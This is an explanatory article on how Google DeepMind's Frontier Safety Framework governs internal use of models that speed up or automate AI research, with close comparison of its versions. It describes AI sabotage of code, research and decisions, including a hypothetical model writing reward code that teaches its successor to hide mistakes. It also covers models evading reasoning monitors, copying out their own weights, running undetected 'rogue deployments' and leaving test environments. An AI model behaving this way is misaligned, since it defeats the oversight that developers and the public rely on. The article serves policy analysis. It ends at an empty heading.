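# How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Governs Internal Use of AI Models and AI-Driven Research

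## Why would a model used only by Google's own staff need safety rules?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, publishes for its most capable AI models. It covers severe risks, such as a model helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon or slipping out of human control. Google handles other risks under separate policies. Google DeepMind has issued four versions: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. The framework is company policy, and the company expects to keep revising it as it understands the risks better.

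Google DeepMind publishes the framework, but its terms refer to Google as a whole. In version 3.1, an internal user is any Google employee, so when Google DeepMind gives a model to engineers elsewhere in Google, their use of it still counts as internal.

Most of the framework covers what Google must check before releasing a model to the public or to paying customers. Since version 3.0, it has also covered some uses that involve only Google's staff. The reasons for this are less obvious than the reasons for testing a product before launch, and understanding them requires a few terms.

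### How the parts fit together

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set these levels, the company identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to play its part. There are critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and machine learning R&D, meaning the research and engineering that produces better AI models. Version 3.1 groups machine learning R&D with misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It also adds tracked capability levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

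Testers run early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to a critical level. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of assessment, so the company examines it more closely and draws up a response plan.

The plan usually consists of security and deployment safeguards. Security safeguards stop people from stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Deployment safeguards include monitoring the model, limiting what it can access, and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Staff then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case. This is an evidence-backed argument, open to assessment,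 that the model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A governance body inside Google decides whether to accept it.

Cyber attacks give the clearest picture of the early stages. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest problems in a set of hacking challenges, up from six for earlier Gemini 2.5 models. That put it over the alert threshold. Testers then tried it on 13 newer challenges that each simulated an entire attack, and in preliminary results it completed none. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

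Numbers like these do not settle the matter by themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and it weighs safeguards by proportionality, "balancing safety with innovation". It therefore matters a good deal that Google does this weighing itself.

### Release, internal use and further training

External deployment means giving a model to anyone outside Google, whether through a public launch or a small trial with trusted testers. Internal deployment means making it available only to Google employees for their work. Further development means continuing to train and improve the model, and the framework does not count this as deployment. A model can be in several of these states at once. For example, engineers may use a saved version to write code while colleagues train the next one. Version 3.1 of the framework generally treats both as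 one model if their basic abilities come from the same foundational training run.

If a model reaches a critical level for machine learning R&D, Google must judge its deployment safeguards adequate before any external deployment and before what version 3.1 calls high-risk internal deployment. The latter covers uses by staff that could enable severe threats, such as automating machine learning R&D or building Google's security infrastructure. Google can develop the model further without this judgement, but it must still protect the weights, because that requirement has no exception for models still in training.

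Companies normally use their newest models internally before releasing them, partly because staff can run a model as soon as it exists and must run it to test it. Before a public launch, the company must also assess the model and build safeguards that hold up against outside users. It may decide not to release a model at all because it is too dangerous, too expensive to run for millions of people, or more valuable as a private tool. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is based on the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

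*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Developers can do this work without releasing a model to customers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses a developer can make of its own models.

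### Harm without a release

Powerful AI models can be dangerous before release, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) names three such dangers: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may itself pursue aims nobody gave it. For ordinary products, release is a sensible time for a safety check because the main danger is to the customer, so carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before they sell anything. METR instead compares powerful AI to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before deployment.

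Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion in its own reasoning about machine learning R&D. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented the first version, raised the worries that models that can do this work would help to spread other dangerous models and that AI abilities would escalate too fast to manage. The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro expands these two worries into four threat models, which are accounts of how harm could come about.

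The first threat is proliferation and misuse. A model that is good at AI research makes it easier for malicious people to build dangerous AI of their own. They would need access to the model or its capabilities, and a public release is the easiest way to get it. But someone who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for a launch, and may be able to strip out the safeguards as well. METR points out that a company can end misuse through a public service by withdrawing it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

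The next risk is systemic dependence on untrusted systems. As researchers hand more of their work to AI, they become more exposed to a capable assistant that quietly subverts that work. This danger arises from internal use, whether or not the model is released, because the people who depend on the assistant are the developer's own staff.

If one country or company automates AI research far more than others do, the gap could cause geopolitical and economic destabilisation by upsetting relations between states or concentrating economic power. This could happen without the model being released. A release might even reduce the harm, because a company that sells access to its best research model shares some of its advantage with its rivals.

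In the last threat model, AI improves faster than human overseers and governments can respond. This acceleration happens inside the laboratory, through models that may never become products. Secrecy would make the problem worse, since regulators who see only released models would learn late how far AI had advanced. METR makes the related argument that the public has a right to know about such developments in time to prepare for them or have a say.

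Google DeepMind describes all four as abstract, uncertain and novel, without historical data, and does not try to quantify them. For its work on cyber attacks, by contrast, experts studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and estimated what each stage cost the attackers. Nobody can do the same for a research laboratory undermined by its own AI, because there is no known case to study. The critical levels for machine learning R&D therefore rest on a general judgement about when stronger safeguards become necessary, which a sceptic can reasonably call speculative.

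In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models at the critical research levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that such use could pose a risk of its own because these models might act without direction, and companies would probably build them into the process of developing and deploying AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in the version published the same day, adds that a model that is very good at AI research gives its owner a commercial incentive to deploy it more widely, which raises the risk further.

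### What sabotage would look like

The second threat model, sabotage, is the hardest to picture because nothing visibly goes wrong. Google DeepMind, drawing on a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, divides it into three kinds. In code sabotage, a model that writes or checks software deliberately leaves a flaw in it. In research sabotage, a model spoils a study, for instance by running an experiment badly on purpose or misreporting the result. In decision sabotage, a model steers people who rely on its advice towards a bad choice.

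A model could make its successor less safe before the public had used either one. In a hypothetical case, a Google team asks a model to write the code that marks its successor's answers during training. The code passes every check the team has, but it gives slightly higher marks to answers that conceal a mistake than to answers that admit one. Over millions of answers, the successor learns to conceal mistakes, and the team then relies on it to write training code for the next model.

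An accidental bug could do the same damage as deliberate sabotage by a model, and reviewers who found the flaw could not easily tell which it was. Sabotage is harder to catch, though, because a model trying to keep a flaw hidden will put it where reviewers are least likely to look.

Phuong and colleagues argue that to cause severe harm in these ways, a model would need both basic situational awareness (a working grasp of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro for Google DeepMind judged it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe that way on its own during internal deployment.

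### The case for leaving internal use alone

There are good arguments against special rules. Google knows who its employees are and can check their backgrounds, limit their access, and dismiss them. It can do little of this with the public. Google DeepMind relies on this reasoning for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, where it judges that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions effectively address insider misuse. For those areas, it requires a review of deployment safeguards only before a release. It also notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones.

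That argument is persuasive for the misuse of a chemistry model, although it remains the company's own assessment. It is much weaker for machine learning R&D. Vetting reduces the chance that an employee steals a model or uses it for crime, but it doesn't stop a model from undermining the work of honest employees. The last two threat models don't require any wrongdoing. Loyal, vetted staff could produce a dangerous concentration of power, or progress too fast for anyone to govern, just by doing their jobs.

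A better argument against restricting internal use is that companies find faults through it. Employees who work with a model every day come across failures that no planned test would have covered, while the company can still fix or abandon the model. Blocking all internal use until a model was proved safe would remove much of the evidence needed for the proof. This argument strongly supports letting staff experiment with new models, but only weakly supports letting a new model write its successor's training code, since a fault introduced there may carry over into the next model before anybody notices. Version 3.1 makes roughly this distinction by singling out high-risk internal uses and leaving the rest alone.

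Dragan and colleagues accepted from the start that safeguards may slow innovation, and Google DeepMind adds that some of them are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. If Google alone held back its research models, a less careful competitor might develop the same capabilities first. This argument against acting alone has some force when the threat is runaway progress, which no single company can prevent. It has little force when the threat is sabotage, because a company that checks the code its models write protects its own systems whether or not its rivals do the same.

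The urgency of such rules depends on what the newest models can do, and the evidence on that is changing. The reassuring judgement on Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run between mid-February and mid-March 2026, of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That is far short of catastrophe, and METR drew the conclusion about AI companies in general, so the two findings can both be true. But the agents METR described were already in use inside the companies, where a check at the point of release would not have reached them.

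## Which AI research abilities does the framework treat as critical?

Google must write a safety case for internal use only once a model reaches a critical level for machine learning R&D. Version 3.1 of the framework defines two such levels. A model reaches acceleration level 1 if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and, as a result, AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches automation level 1 if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

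The two abilities would probably appear together, according to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro. The company still gave each its own level because either one alone might raise some of the risks.

### How the definitions changed

Google DeepMind has set two levels for AI research since the first version of the framework, but it has renamed and rewritten them twice.

| Version | Speeding up research | Taking over research | Recommended security |
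|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Could significantly accelerate AI research", e.g. algorithmic progress "by 3X" | The whole research pipeline, "at a fraction of human labor costs" | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Can or has been used" to accelerate progress, "e.g. 2x" from 2020–2024 rates | The whole pipeline, "at a competitive cost" | Level 3; level 4 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | "Has been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates" | The work of "any team of researchers at Google", at "approximately comparable" cost | Level 3; level 4 |

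The "3X" in version 1.0 referred to algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods rather than more computing power or data. At three times the usual pace, a year's worth of better methods would arrive in four months. Google DeepMind also warned in that version that a model able to automate the whole pipeline cheaply might enable "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three.

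In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the remark about hyperbolic growth and cut the example speed-up from three times to two. The two numbers measure different things, so the smaller one does not necessarily mean a lower bar. The earlier figure covered only better methods, while version 2.0 counted all AI progress, including the part that comes from bigger computers and more data. Suppose that better methods supply half of each year's progress. If methods improve three times as fast and everything else continues as before, total progress doubles (1.5 + 0.5 = 2). On that assumption, the two examples describe the same speed-up. The real shares may be quite different, and Google DeepMind did not explain the change in version 2.0.

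In version 3.0, Google DeepMind deleted both the "2x" and the years 2020 to 2024, and shortened "can or has been used" to "has been used". It also moved machine learning R&D from the section on misuse, which covered the risk of malicious people getting hold of a model, to its own section.

Version 3.1 did not change either definition. It added tracked levels below some of the critical ones, but the only tracked level for machine learning R&D and misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model that moderately speeds up research therefore reaches no level, although it may still cross an alert threshold.

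### Acceleration level 1

Acceleration level 1 describes something that has already happened, whereas the framework's other critical levels describe an ability, such as giving a poorly resourced group real help with a weapon. Suppose Google's researchers use a model for a year and their work speeds up enough to meet the definition. If the company then trains a successor that is better at research in every way, the successor does not meet the definition as written on the day its training ends, because nobody has used it yet. Google would presumably treat it as having reached the level anyway, but the old phrase "can or has been used" would have clearly covered it.

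There is a reasonable case for waiting for results, because a model can do well on research exercises and still speed up a laboratory very little. Staff may need time to learn how to use it, or experiments may have to wait for computing power. A definition that depends on results will not raise a false alarm about such a model.

The drawback is that Google can show a model has substantially sped up AI progress only after the model has been doing so for some time. By then, progress may already have outpaced oversight, which is one of the harms the company fears. Most of the early warning therefore has to come from the alert threshold.

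Faster AI research makes that threshold harder to set. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold rise in effective compute, which combines a model's size, data, methods and computing power into one measure. A model that doubles the pace of research doubles how much can change in three months. The company dropped the fixed intervals in version 2.0. Under version 3.1, it can test more often or move an alert threshold if fast progress reduces its safety margin.

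Google DeepMind has one more protection against late warnings. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. It could not at first rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it later concluded that the model was below the level. This precaution suits doubts about a model's hidden abilities. It is less useful for acceleration level 1, which depends on whether a speed-up has taken place. A powerful model that nobody has yet used has clearly not caused one, so the precaution would not apply.

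The phrase "resulting in" makes causation part of the definition, so Google would have to separate the model's contribution from the effects of more chips, more staff or good ideas that people had without AI. The definition also doesn't specify whose progress counts. Version 1.0 referred to research at a cutting-edge laboratory or at other research groups, while the current text refers only to "AI progress". If this means progress across the whole field, a model that Google used only internally could double Google's own pace but hardly change the field's.

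### Automation level 1

This definition keeps the word "can", so a model may reach the level without anyone having used it for research. The word "fully" excludes a model that needs people to choose the questions, check the results or fix failed experiments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved, which falls short of full automation.

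"Any team" could mean every team or at least one. The difference matters because a model might replace a small group that mostly cleans training data years before it could replace the people who design new kinds of model. "Every team" fits the framework better, since a model that could take over only the easiest job in the company would hardly need the strongest security that Google DeepMind recommends, but the company does not say which it means.

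The definition uses teams "at Google" as its benchmark. Those teams are among the strongest in the field, so a model could be capable of running every team at a weaker laboratory and still fall short of the level. The definition also covers only researchers who work on improving AI capabilities. It leaves out safety researchers, and it may leave out chip designers and data-centre engineers, whose work also makes AI better.

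Replacing the "AI R&D pipeline" with the work of teams probably made the level a little easier to reach. A full pipeline also requires coordinating the teams and deciding which projects deserve the most computing power, and a model that could do each team's job might still be unable to do those things. The new wording is also easier to test, because Google can compare a model with a real team.

The cost condition has also loosened. Version 1.0 required the model to do the work for a fraction of what people cost. Now it only has to cost about the same, so a model can reach the level earlier, while it is still expensive to run. "All-inclusive" presumably means that Google should count the model's computing bill as well as the staff's pay and overheads, though it does not define the term.

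Version 2.0 also specified that the people in the comparison had AI tools to help them. The framework no longer includes that detail, which could change the result in a close case. Suppose ten researchers with AI tools can do a job for $10 million a year, while twenty researchers without them would be needed to do it for $20 million. A model that does the job for $18 million is comparable in cost to the twenty researchers but far more expensive than the ten.

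### Meeting one level without the other

Suppose Google gives a new model to all its AI researchers. The model writes their code, fixes failed experiments overnight and drafts summaries of the results. Within a year, the company is making progress twice as fast as before, mostly because of the model. People still decide what to study and when to abandon an idea, and no team could hand its whole job over to the model. This model has reached acceleration level 1, if doubling the pace counts as substantial, but it is far from automation level 1.

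Suppose instead that a model can do the work of any of Google's AI teams at the same cost, and Google replaces several teams with it. Those teams were already using all the computing power the company could spare for experiments, so the model runs about as many experiments as they did, learns about as much from them, and progress continues at the same pace. The model has reached automation level 1 without reaching acceleration level 1. It still creates a danger, because the people who might have noticed a flaw in the work are no longer doing it.

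The second case is less likely to last. A company that can copy a researcher at will has a strong reason to look for ways around its shortage of computing power, for example by having the copies design experiments that need less of it. This may be why Google DeepMind expects the two abilities to arrive together.

### Google's own progress as evidence

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to design its tests conservatively and assume that outsiders will try harder than its staff and get more out of the model. A criminal group might spend months working out how to get useful help with a cyber attack from a model that the staff had examined for a few weeks.

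Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has argued that AI research is different because the company is a leader in AI and does "not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into ML R&D". If Google's own researchers cannot speed up their work much with a model, someone who stole it probably could not either. When Google DeepMind judges whether a model is near or at either level, it may therefore consider how far AI has accelerated its own research, alongside its tests.

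The reasoning is mostly sound. Real research with real budgets is a better guide to a model's usefulness than any set of exercises. Acceleration level 1 also more or less requires evidence from practice, because no exercise could show that a model "has been used" to do anything. Google DeepMind introduced this note and the new definition in the same version, and the two are consistent.

The argument assumes that effort is what matters. But large organisations change their habits slowly, and a smaller rival that had built its whole way of working around AI might get more from the same model with less effort. Google's own progress would then understate what the model could do for other organisations.

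Evidence from practice is also weaker for automation than for acceleration. Google can see its research speed up during ordinary work, but it will learn whether a model can replace a whole team only if someone tries it. If nobody does, the lack of a fully automated team at Google is weak evidence that one is impossible.

The company decides how much weight this evidence gets. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said it might base an alert threshold for AI research on its own progress rather than on test scores. Version 3.1 omits that sentence but allows the alert thresholds for every critical level to draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When the company assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it cited a score well below the alert threshold on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. By October 2026, Google DeepMind had added a broader assessment of the risks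 from AI research, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

### How well Google should guard the weights

Version 1.0 described five grades of security, numbered 0 to 4, but did not assign any of them to a critical level. Google DeepMind assigned security levels to the critical levels in version 2.0, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommended security level 3 for a model that speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that automates it, and it has kept those recommendations ever since. When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described the security it recommended for machine learning R&D as particularly high. For the critical levels covering weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, it recommended only security level 2 in version 3.0 and recommends level 2+ in version 3.1.

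In version 3.1, level 3 may include measures to stop any employee from accessing the weights alone, harden the company's systems and prevent data theft. Level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights, protect data centres better and give attackers fewer points to target. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals and principles but does not adopt its lists of concrete measures. It says that RAND did not design the scale for this kind of risk, but that nothing more useful exists yet.

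Google DeepMind says that someone who stole a model at acceleration level 1 could move much faster towards more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. It recommends security no higher than level 3 because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit, a reason it added in version 3.0. This argument weakens if the surrounding software becomes easy to copy or if a stolen model can help rebuild it.

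A thief who stole a model at automation level 1 and had enough computing power might soon reach abilities far beyond those in the framework's other critical levels. Google DeepMind says this could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman systems. Version 2.0 attributed the danger to "an actor" with such a model. Since version 3.0, the text has read "an actor (or AI systems)", which allows for AI itself gaining from the escape. The company also says its security measures protect against a model copying its own weights out of Google.

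Google DeepMind recommends level 4 security on the condition that it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google DeepMind accepts that security this strict may slow innovation substantially. If only one company adopted it, thieves could steal a similar model from a competitor, and the world would be little safer.

Under version 3.1, Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If a rival secured an equally capable model at level 3, Google could keep its own model at level 3 without breaking the framework. Google DeepMind was more direct in version 2.0, where it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It later removed that sentence, but the comparison with other companies remains.

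The argument has some force when several companies have equally capable models. It has very little when Google is the first to build one, because a thief couldn't steal a comparable model from anyone else. A theft would also have the largest effect in that case.

### What the missing numbers cost

Google DeepMind never made its numbers binding. It introduced both the threefold and the twofold speed-up with "e.g.", as examples. Even a company that promised to act at "2x" would have to decide what to count, since progress might double on coding tests while hardly changing on another measure. The framework therefore never had a precise test, even before Google DeepMind removed the figure.

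The change removed the rough sense of scale that the old example gave. Without it, one engineer might call a 30 per cent speed-up substantial, while another might wait until the pace of progress had doubled. The old example suggested that 30 per cent was too little.

Google DeepMind bases these levels on a holistic judgement because it considers the threats too uncertain to model quantitatively. That uncertainty is a good reason not to claim that doubling progress causes a particular amount of harm, but a weaker reason to delete the "2x" example, since the threats were no better understood when Google DeepMind published it in February 2025. A threshold can be useful even if nobody has calculated it. Many countries, for example, set the voting age at 18 without proving that people develop sound judgement at exactly that age.

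Losing the dates matters more than losing the figure. Suppose AI progress, on some agreed scale, ran at 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, then at 14 points in 2025, 18 in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Progress in 2027 would be double the 2020–2024 rate, but just over half again as fast as the average of the previous four years, which is 13 points. Both baselines are "historical rates". If AI had already caused part of the speed-up in 2025 and 2026, the second baseline would hide some of the effect that the level is meant to detect.

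The definition counts an acceleration only if the model's use caused it. Without this requirement, the fixed 2020–2024 period would become a less reliable baseline over time, because progress by 2030 might be much faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

On balance, the current wording reflects what Google knows slightly more accurately, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. Google's staff, who can see the company's research records, may be able to apply it consistently. An outsider who disagreed with their verdict could not say which part of the definition the staff had misapplied. Google DeepMind could keep its holistic judgement and still publish the period and measure of progress it uses.

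## What must happen before a model is put to risky use inside Google?

Once a model reaches either research level, Google's staff need safeguards, a residual risk assessment, a safety case and the approval of a governance body before they put it to a high-risk use. Google DeepMind required no approval for internal use until September 2025, and in April 2026 it changed which uses need approval.

### Internal use in versions 1.0 and 2.0

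In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described four grades of deployment safeguard, numbered 0 to 3, and mentioned internal use only in the top two. Grade 2 included some protection against employees improperly accessing a dangerous capability, such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. Grade 3 was for capabilities that nobody should be able to access, and it allowed only tightly restricted and monitored internal use. The company called these grades illustrative and had not yet matched them to its critical levels. A model that sped up AI research would therefore not have triggered any specific check on how staff used it.

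In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced the grades with a single procedure. Staff had to build safeguards and write a safety case, and a corporate governance body had to approve the safety case. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the version, explained that all critical capabilities warranted this thorough process. But approval was required only before "general availability deployment", meaning a public launch for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. The rule did not cover a trial with a few hundred selected customers, or anything Google's own staff did with a model. The company still classed machine learning R&D as a misuse risk, which may explain the focus on outsiders.

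Another part of version 2.0, a plan for models that might purposely undermine human control, could have affected internal use. If a model became good enough at working out its situation and evading basic oversight, an automated monitor would read its written reasoning in "high-stakes deployments". Google DeepMind did not say whether these included internal deployments, and it did not require anyone to approve them.

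In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind said that it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached a testing threshold before the right safeguards were ready. In version 2.0 it said only that a response plan might involve a hold, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such sentence. Under those two versions, Google still may not begin a deployment that needs approval until it is approved, but neither describes what happens to a use already under way.

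### The procedure in version 3.0

Version 3.0 was the first to require approval for some purely internal uses. The rule applied to "large scale" internal deployments of models that had reached acceleration level 1 or automation level 1.

Google DeepMind staff began with the safeguards, listing limits on the model's affordances (the tools, data and systems it can act on), monitoring the model and escalating suspicious behaviour, auditing, and alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. These differ from the usual protections on a public chatbot. Training a model to refuse questions about explosives does little good if the worry is that it will spoil an experiment.

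Staff then tested whether the safeguards would hold up in internal as well as external use. They could use automated tests, threat modelling and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the protections. If the tests exposed a weakness, staff improved the safeguards. The test results went into the safety case, along with other evidence, such as how likely the model was to get around its safeguards and what would follow if it did. Staff could also take into account that the model might become more capable after the assessment, for example by gaining new tools.

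A body that Google DeepMind called "the appropriate governance function" then reviewed the safety case. Google could go ahead with the deployment only after this body had found the case adequate for each critical level the model had reached. The safeguards passed if the evidence suggested that they had reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level, though the company did not define "acceptable".

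After deployment, staff might update the safety case and the safeguards if monitoring showed a need, and any material update to the case went back to the governance function. The company set no schedule for updates and no expiry date for approvals, so an approval could stand until someone saw a reason to reopen it. The company's term "post-market monitoring" suits a product with customers better than a tool that only employees use. The internal equivalent would be logs and incident reports from staff.

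The weakest part of the rule was its trigger, because Google DeepMind never defined "large scale". It could refer to the number of employees using a model, the number of copies running at once, or the computing power those copies used. One team running 10,000 copies of an agent would be large scale by the last two measures but not by the first. The company also introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "for example", which left it free to accept the risk on other grounds. It removed those words in version 3.1.

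### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" and added a glossary defining the new term. A high-risk internal deployment is one for "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine learning R&D. Whether a review takes place no longer depends on the number of users, though staff may still treat a small, private deployment as less risky when they assess it.

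Google DeepMind did not mention this switch among the six changes in its change log or publish a separate announcement. It added a short note to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues, which still describes the rule as covering large-scale internal deployments. A reader has to compare the two versions line by line to notice the difference.

The new trigger fits the sabotage threat better. A single agent with permission to change training code could do more damage than thousands of employees using the same model to edit emails, and under version 3.0 Google could have classified that agent's use as small-scale and skipped the review. However, the new trigger also leaves out some uses that the old one covered. If most of the company relied on one model for ordinary work, Google might judge that no single use was high-risk, even though widespread dependence on an untrusted system is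 one of the harms it fears.

Outsiders also have a harder time telling whether a use is high-risk. They could at least argue about the number of users or copies. To decide whether a use could enable a severe threat, Google must judge the threat before doing the assessment meant to examine it. If staff wrongly classify a use as low-risk, the later steps that could correct the mistake never happen.

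Version 3.1 also changed how safeguards are assessed. In version 3.0, this assessment was a safety case. Now staff first carry out a residual risk assessment for any model that has reached a tracked or critical level, and they add a safety case only at a critical level. The governance function now decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, using any safety case as part of the evidence. It presumably would not approve a use with a poor safety case, but version 3.0 stated more directly that the case itself had to be adequate.

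Google DeepMind also tied the test to harm "from the proposed deployment", so approval to use a model for building security software should not extend to having it run training experiments. However, the company does not explicitly say that a new purpose needs a new review.

The table shows what version 3.1 requires at each level.

| Level the model has reached | Review before high-risk internal use | Protection of the weights |
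|---|---|---|
| None | None | Google's general security practices |
| Critical level for weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation | None | Security level 2+, or other security that Google judges adequate |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) | Residual risk assessment and approval | Security that Google judges adequate |
| Acceleration level 1 or automation level 1 | Residual risk assessment, safety case and approval | Security level 3 or 4 respectively, or other security that Google judges adequate |

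These rules were still current in autumn 2026. Version 3.1 is at the top of Google DeepMind's list of versions, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported on 23 September that it was still the newest one listed. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind assessed weapons risks against both critical and tracked levels, a distinction that version 3.1 introduced.

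### The stealth and situational awareness level

A model reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind defines situational awareness as a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it operates in, and stealth as its ability to get around basic oversight. The level does not depend on how good the model is at research.

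This can bring internal use under review long before a model reaches a research level. Suppose Google wants to use a model to build the system that controls which employees can access the model weights. The model is a mediocre researcher, but it can tell when it is being tested and can evade simple checks on its work. Under version 3.0, Google would not have needed a safety case, because the model has not sped up AI research and cannot replace a research team. Under version 3.1, Google must assess the residual risk and get approval, because building security infrastructure is a high-risk use.

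Google must also periodically assess misalignment risk for any model at this level, though it does not say how often. The assessments may cover the model's abilities, its tendency to misbehave and Google's defences against misbehaviour, and they must take account of high-risk internal uses. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as having a monitor read the model's written reasoning.

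The tracked level's definition is almost word for word that of a critical level in versions 2.0 and 3.0, which Google DeepMind described in 3.0 as illustrative and did not connect to any conditions for accepting risk. The level now has consequences, but the company associates it with significant harm rather than severe harm, as before, and no longer requires the strongest form of evidence to accept the risk. Version 3.1 also has no equivalent of the older versions' second level, which covered models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their reasoning.

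That omission matters because the company gives monitoring of the model's reasoning as its example when describing this tracked level, although its general list of safeguards for research and misalignment risks also applies. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's latest model, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

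Google can also accept the risk at this level without showing that its safeguards are strong enough, if it decides that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make misalignment dangerous. This would be reasonable for a model whose behaviour was well understood. But a model reaches this level partly by being good at avoiding oversight, so it might also hide its tendencies from the people testing it. Evidence of good behaviour is therefore less reliable for these models than for less capable ones, even though it matters more.

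*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls this arguably the most important tracked level to get right. It also calls the definition notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The criticism is fair, although the vagueness has one advantage, because "cannot rule out" puts the burden on Google to show that a model lacks these abilities, so doubt should lead to a review. But without a published test, outsiders cannot tell how much doubt is enough to trigger one.

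### What the rule leaves out

Further development needs no approval at any level, so Google may keep training a model that has reached automation level 1 while still working on the safety case. Some exemption is necessary, because staff cannot make a model safer without working on it. However, training and testing can be dangerous too. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that OpenAI models left their testing environment and accessed platforms on the open internet. Google would probably count a test like that as further development, so the review of deployment safeguards would not apply.

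Internal use is also exempt under the levels for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, because Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls on employees sufficient. For example, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said in the launch announcement for Gemini 4 Argon that the company would release the model "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its internal teams, as Hindustan Times reported. Google is leaving the guardrails out because a model that refuses to discuss software flaws is of little help to the people who fix them. Even if Argon had reached the critical level for cyber attacks, Google would not have needed to review its deployment safeguards before giving the model to its internal teams.

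The same use could still need a review for a different reason. Finding and repairing flaws in Google's own systems is close to "building internal security infrastructure", which Google gives as an example of a high-risk use. If a model used in this way had reached the stealth level, Google would have to assess the risk of the model leaving a vulnerability in those systems.

Any internal use that Google does not judge high-risk is also exempt, even for a model at automation level 1. Staff could use such a model to plan marketing or answer questions about company policy without a new review. That is sensible if the model can do nothing else in that role, but less so if it also has access to the company's code, since an agent able to circumvent oversight might not stay within the purpose its users intended.

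### Three cases

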